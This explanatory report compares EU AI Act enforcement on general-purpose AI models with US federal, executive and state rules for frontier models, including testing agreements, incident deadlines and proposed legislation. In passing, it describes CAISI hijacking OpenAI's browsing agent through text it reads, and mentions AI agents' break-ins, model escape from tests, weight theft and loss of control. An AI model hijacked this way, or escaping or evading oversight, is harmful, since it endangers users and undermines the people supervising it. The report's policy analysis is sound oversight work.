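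The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. The developer can skip this step for a given risk if the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few people outside the labs can test a frontier model. The evaluators test only the model and do not audit whether the company has followed its own framework.

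The **incident deadlines** are the most exact part of the chapter. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's own files | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
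| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

Other commitments cover the company's internal organisation and are much vaguer. Commitment 8, for example, requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people who hold them enough resources, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still clarifying this one commitment. It focused on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification, and it included a checklist for companies. The Code turns some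 of the Act's open standards into rules but narrows others only slightly.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

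Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't release it from its obligations under Articles 53 and 55. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission decides whether they are. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will place more trust in signatories and that other providers should expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

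Signing the Code protects a developer less than following a technical standard would. If a developer follows a European harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A developer that follows the Code has a good argument that it complies, but the law does not presume it. The Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code, because the Code is voluntary, but it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine for breaking the Act.

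Signatories received one concrete benefit in the first year, which has now expired. The AI Office promised that until 2 August 2026 it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not enforce the duties on model providers during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use three powers that Christoph describes as escalating steps.

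The AI Office's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request documents and information. If the answers are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, which covers **corrective measures**, the AI Office can ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission may make those commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

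Article 101 backs all three powers with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 3% limit also applies to companies that ignore a request or deny access. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million, but the 1% figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. Companies can challenge any fine before the Court of Justice.

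Having the AI Office as the only enforcer avoids a problem that has slowed the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with different resources and levels of enthusiasm. But if the AI Office is slow or short of staff, no other authority can step in.

Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The law firm WSGR therefore advises companies to work out a separate timeline for each model.

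### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, notes that the document was more complex than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that one set of the Commission's questions to AI developers concerned security, which she described as preventing humans or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Others covered how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She did not name the companies, but said some providers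 had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. The companies were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). They had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions, which suggests that the Commission was partly trying to collect paperwork that was a year overdue.

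Companies have a legal duty to answer. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering. EU competition law has a similar two-stage procedure, which probably explains the word "simple" in the title.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about break-ins by their AI agents, after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked both for more details in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

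That is a fairly quick start by the Commission's standards. Christoph's closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year. A fine under the AI Act before late 2027 would be faster than under the Digital Services Act.

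### Staff

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but only a minority work on the safety of advanced models. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit has over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people.

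Both figures are small for the work. The unit has to read model reports, assess frameworks, follow up on incidents and, if it uses Article 92, test models for four kinds of catastrophic risk. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. A report by Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030, roughly four times the present number.

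The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and it can get evaluators from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on GPAI models. These channels may be as useful as extra staff, because an employee can reveal something missing from a model report.

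### Can the Commission check what companies tell it?

The most serious criticism of the system is that it relies on what developers say about themselves. The developer estimates its own training compute, reports that it has crossed the threshold, sets its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests, writes the report on the results and chooses the outside evaluators.

The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders made this argument in November 2026. They included the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about compute use and evaluation results, and urged the Commission to follow its information requests with the stronger powers, up to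 fines and removal from the market.

The Commission had explained its preference for cooperation before the letter appeared. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, where the AI Office and a provider review the provider's methods and try to improve them, as the Commission's "first tool of choice". The AI Office said it would continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues after August 2026, and reserve its formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough. Virkkunen added in a reply to Parliament that, from that month, providers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

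This answers part of the criticism. Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and could not require it. Now a refusal can lead to a fine. But dialogues and document requests still depend on information the company supplies. Only an evaluation under Article 92 would let the AI Office run its own tests and compare the results with the company's.

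With around 40 people, the AI Office could not check everything developers report, and it probably does not need to. Tax authorities also rely on what people declare, and they keep most people honest by auditing some of them. Claims about compute may be the easiest to verify, since cloud providers have their own records. Evaluation results are much harder to verify, because the AI Office would need people who can get as much out of a model as its developer can. A few thorough evaluations of leading models would give every developer a reason to report accurately, as long as developers could not predict which models the AI Office would choose.

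## How US federal bodies deal with frontier models

No US federal body has the same job as the EU's AI Office. Product regulators, the courts, a testing centre in the Commerce Department and the security agencies each have some power over frontier models. Most of that power applies only once a model is part of a product or has hurt someone. The bodies that look at models earlier mostly depend on the developer's consent.

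### Regulators of particular products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an AI product off the market if it is a medical device. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The software tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the image. Before authorisation, the maker ran a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA's process is stricter in one respect than the AI Act's duties for frontier models, which do not require a regulator's approval before a model goes on sale.

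The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use, which the agency judges largely from the maker's claims. A tool sold to diagnose disease from a photograph needs a trial. A chatbot that will comment on the same photograph is generally not a medical device unless its developer offers it for diagnosis, so it needs no trial, even though it may have far more users.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can force a recall if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, updating their software remotely, after NHTSA investigated its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, and concluded that the controls for keeping drivers attentive could be inadequate. The investigation had taken more than two years, during which a frontier developer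 would probably have replaced its model several times. In April 2024 the agency opened another investigation into whether the fix worked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to having a general power, because it enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that covers most industries. In 2024 it charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, with giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling the review feature. In December 2025 the FTC set the settlement aside because it decided that its complaint did not show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal favored model developers, since the original theory would have made a company responsible for what customers did with a general writing tool.

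The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it asked seven firms, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, how they test companion chatbots for effects on children. The AI Office has a similar power to request information, but the FTC has no rules specific to AI models to check the answers against.

The FDA, NHTSA and the FTC cannot inspect a training run simply because the model might turn out to be dangerous. The FDA needs a medical device, NHTSA needs a vehicle or vehicle equipment, and the FTC needs a business practice that misleads or injures consumers. The FTC has acted on training only when the problem was the data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete models built from its users' pictures after the company had misled them about facial recognition. If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model,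 the FDA will examine the tool, much as the AI Act's high-risk rules would require, but federal law has no counterpart to the Act's separate duties for the company that made the model.

### Lawsuits against developers

State law governs most liability for AI harm, even in federal court. A person suing for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff can sometimes win without proving carelessness by showing that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was practical or because it lacked a warning. Judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product before applying that test.

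The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

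Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. That claim matters to any developer whose model runs inside another firm's product. But the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no appeals court will review the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the leading case against a frontier developer. The parents of a 16-year-old sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of the underlying model. In November, OpenAI responded that the boy had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By then, seven more suits had accused the company of similar failures. The main dispute in such cases is whether the chatbot caused the harm. A jury has to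 decide what a troubled person would have done without it, and the transcripts can support either side.

OpenAI has already won one case involving negligence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, finding that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and that releasing a model that sometimes makes things up was not negligent in itself.

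In these cases the victim was easy to identify and there was a record of the conversation. The victim of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model had helped the attacker. Courts also often hold that a stranger's crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and chemical weapons.

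CAISI cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. Under the agreements, CAISI staff can test major new models before and after release and tell the company what they find.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking an agent through the text it reads, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

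The company's own staff had underestimated the problem, which is a good argument for outside testing. It is less clear what would happen if a developer disputed a serious CAISI finding. CAISI could not make the developer fix the flaw or delay the release.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the security agencies the leading role instead. Section 3 sets out a process with four steps:

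1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking, and a threshold above which the government considers it a covered frontier model.
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and several other officials.
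3. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

If a developer plans to give its partners a new model on 1 October, the government could examine it from 1 September. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that this 30-day period comes before the partner release, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so the public might get the model in mid-October or much later.

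The reasoning behind early access is specific to cybersecurity. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so giving it to defenders first lets them repair their systems. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. Early access helps much less against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there is no equivalent of a software patch.

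Testing a model's capabilities avoids the weakness of compute thresholds, which measure ability only indirectly. But the designation determines only whether the government gets early access to a model. The order does not specify what safeguards a covered model needs, or what happens if the agencies think it is too dangerous to release. Section 3 also rules out using the order to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

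NIST has only a small role in this process. Its director advises on the design of the benchmark and the voluntary scheme, but is not among the officials the NSA must consult about designations. CAISI, the civilian body within NIST that already tests frontier models, therefore has no formal say in which models the order covers.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing crimes, such as computer fraud, and creates no new ones.

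### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official said they had finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but would not say what the framework contained. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August.

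Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, since an early version might behave quite differently from the final one.

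The framework exempts open models, whose files anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This fits the administration's wish to encourage them. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms the exemption. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because their makers have no reason to cooperate. That is true, but it does not explain why American companies' open models, the hardest kind to withdraw later, should be exempt before release.

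The White House did not publish the framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still described the framework as unpublished on 13 October.

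### Should one agency set the test and judge the result?

Oddly, the order has the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these roles weakens the process, because no outsider with the right expertise can catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model is released without the agencies seeing it first, and nobody outside them would know until someone used it in an attack. If it is too low, companies delay harmless products. The order also lacks criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether officials chose them fairly.

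The Federation proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute assess the evaluation standards. These centres do secret work for the government under long-term contracts and take no money from AI developers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

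This would probably catch some technical errors, but it would provide less independence from the government because the Defense Department would choose the assessors, already funds many of them, and is the NSA's parent department.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret. Attackers would learn from a published benchmark which skills the agencies fear most, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that it could not publish. Making the scheme voluntary let the agencies set it up in two months without waiting for Congress. A company may also show more to an examiner that cannot fine it.

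These arguments are much weaker for the framework, which deals mainly with procedure. Companies and the public could know how long a review lasts, how the government protects a model and how it picks partners without learning anything about the test. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House official who spoke to Axios replied, in effect, that the government does not have to publish something just because it is unclassified.

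### How voluntary the process is

A developer can stay out of the process without penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that doing so could put a company at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The law firm McDermott says in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the scheme could also evolve into a standard of care. A court applying negligence law might then treat a developer that had skipped the government's test as careless, although a jury would struggle to apply a standard whose terms it could not read.

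Export controls apply more direct pressure. The June directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was an "is-informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

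The legal basis was doubtful. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A pending bill would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive, but the department withdrew the controls within three weeks, so a court may never settle the question. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

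After that, other developers had good reason to cooperate. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to one of its models the same month. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. That is a slight overstatement, because the agencies have no general power to refuse permission under known rules, as a licensing authority does. But the government has shown that it can take a model offline within a day, so developers that want to avoid this will probably volunteer for the test.

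### The September accord

On 29 September, six companies made a broader set of promises in an accord signed with Trump at the White House. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and form a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

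Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In December the task force agreed on deadlines with the companies. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety monitoring team, an external auditor and a timeline for technical controls, and minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

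The accord covers more than hacking, and its audits would examine whether a company's controls work. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. The FTC might be able to enforce the promises to some extent. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one. Its present leadership took part in the accord, though, and might prefer to negotiate.

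### Risks that no federal body covers

The EU's Code of Practice makes developers examine four risks for every systemic-risk model. Federal coverage of the same risks is uneven.

| Risk | Federal testing before release | Federal action after harm or a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | NSA and CAISI, if the developer agrees | Prosecution of attackers; export controls |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Prosecution of users; possibly export controls |
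| Loss of human control | No agency has a clear mandate | Possibly export controls, if officials can cite national security |
| Harmful manipulation | No agency has a clear mandate | FTC action if a company deceives or unfairly injures consumers |

Loss of control is the most serious gap. The order's benchmark would not flag a model that pursued a goal its developer never intended unless the model was also unusually good at hacking. The accord's auditors may look for such behaviour, but they work for the company. Large-scale political manipulation also falls mostly outside the FTC's powers, since the people it affects may not be anyone's customers.

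Another gap is that a developer may use a model internally for months before release, and federal officials have no general right to know that it exists. The order offers a way to ask about models under development, but the developer has to make the first contact. The AI Act covers this period somewhat better, because its duty to notify the Commission can apply during training.

Federal law also imposes no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by a frontier model. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so officials can look for patterns across manufacturers. If a model breaks out of a test environment, however, federal officials usually depend on the developer to tell them. The bill under negotiation in the Senate could change some of this, but for now the binding duties to report such incidents come from state law.

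## State frontier laws and the fight over a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to do much of what federal agencies can only request. Their laws impose duties before any harm occurs and back them with fines, so the American system is not purely reactive. Congress is considering several bills on the same subject, most of which would replace the state laws.

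### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

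A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model's weights, or parameters, from theft. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any major change within 30 days.

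Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

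Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign spy agency stole a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this rule, but a company that signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report it.

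SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the AI Act's 3% limit would allow a fine of $15 million.

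California's method is close to the EU's. In both places the company writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, and the authorities can act if it doesn't do what it promised. The main difference is that California makes the company publish the framework, with redactions for trade secrets and security, while under the EU's Code the company sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office. Publication lets researchers and rivals look for weaknesses, but the AI Office gets details that a published version can leave out.

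### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments, adopted in March 2026, made it similar to SB 53.

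| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection and an anonymous channel | No specific protection; general labour law applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

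New York also created an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and collect fees from developers. California has no comparable regulator.

Illinois's law, SB 315, adds an independent audit, while California and New York mostly rely on what companies report about themselves and what employees disclose.

CSIS observes that the modest state bills became law and the stricter ones stalled. In 2024, Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. None of the three state laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

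### What preemption means

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed, as with the federal minimum wage, which is less than half of California's. Congress can also set a ceiling. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this also blocks many lawsuits over devices the FDA had approved. The wording of a preemption clause can therefore decide whether victims can sue, as well as which regulator is in charge.

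Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without putting anything in their place. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He directed his advisers to draft a national law for Congress.

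The order didn't itself cancel any state law, so the task force has to win in court to block one. It could argue that a law like SB 53 burdens trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. It could also argue that SB 53 conflicts with federal law, but Congress has passed no law on frontier safety.

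Free speech is probably the better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated controversial content. SB 53 requires developers to publish their views on how dangerous their products are. A court might treat that requirement the same way, or it might see it as an ordinary safety disclosure, like a warning label.

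### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, two days after Executive Order 14409, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt some state laws in exchange for new federal requirements on AI developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but still let them regulate how the models are used. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

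The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as turning the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce them. But the freeze went beyond frontier safety and would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as the AI Act does in Europe.

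Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

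### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no expiry date. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
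| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some developers that the state laws miss. A start-up that has raised and spent $3 billion but earned only $100 million falls outside California's main duties, however capable its model is. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a developer that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP would not be covered. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model individually.

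The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a broader incident rule than California's. It would count any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control as an incident, whether or not someone is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report.

**Outside assessment.** The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework. Private "independent verification organisations" would assess whether very large developers' frameworks were good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If one decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

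Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* counts independent assurance among the bill's main features. No market for it exists yet, so the group argues elsewhere that the government should provide it at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar point about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which also relied on private assessors. It noted that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent.

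The assessors would find a developer's safeguards acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pass, because its expected harm is $10 billion. Read literally, the test would allow this even if a $30 million safeguard would remove the risk. A court applying ordinary negligence law would expect the company to buy the safeguard. The Under Secretary could set stricter requirements by regulation, but this definition of acceptable safeguards gives companies a good argument against them.

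**Emergency orders.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The process would have several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A decision follows within 30 days of the request.
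3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order backed by written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Violating an order could lead to fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. These terms are much clearer than those of the June directive against Anthropic's models, which had no published conditions. But a court generally could not review an order until it became final. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the FRONTIER Act could end before a judge reviewed it, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional.

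The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the government from improvising restrictions, as it did in June, but only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of its reason. Officials acting on a separate concern, such as a foreign army using the model, might still be able to use export controls.

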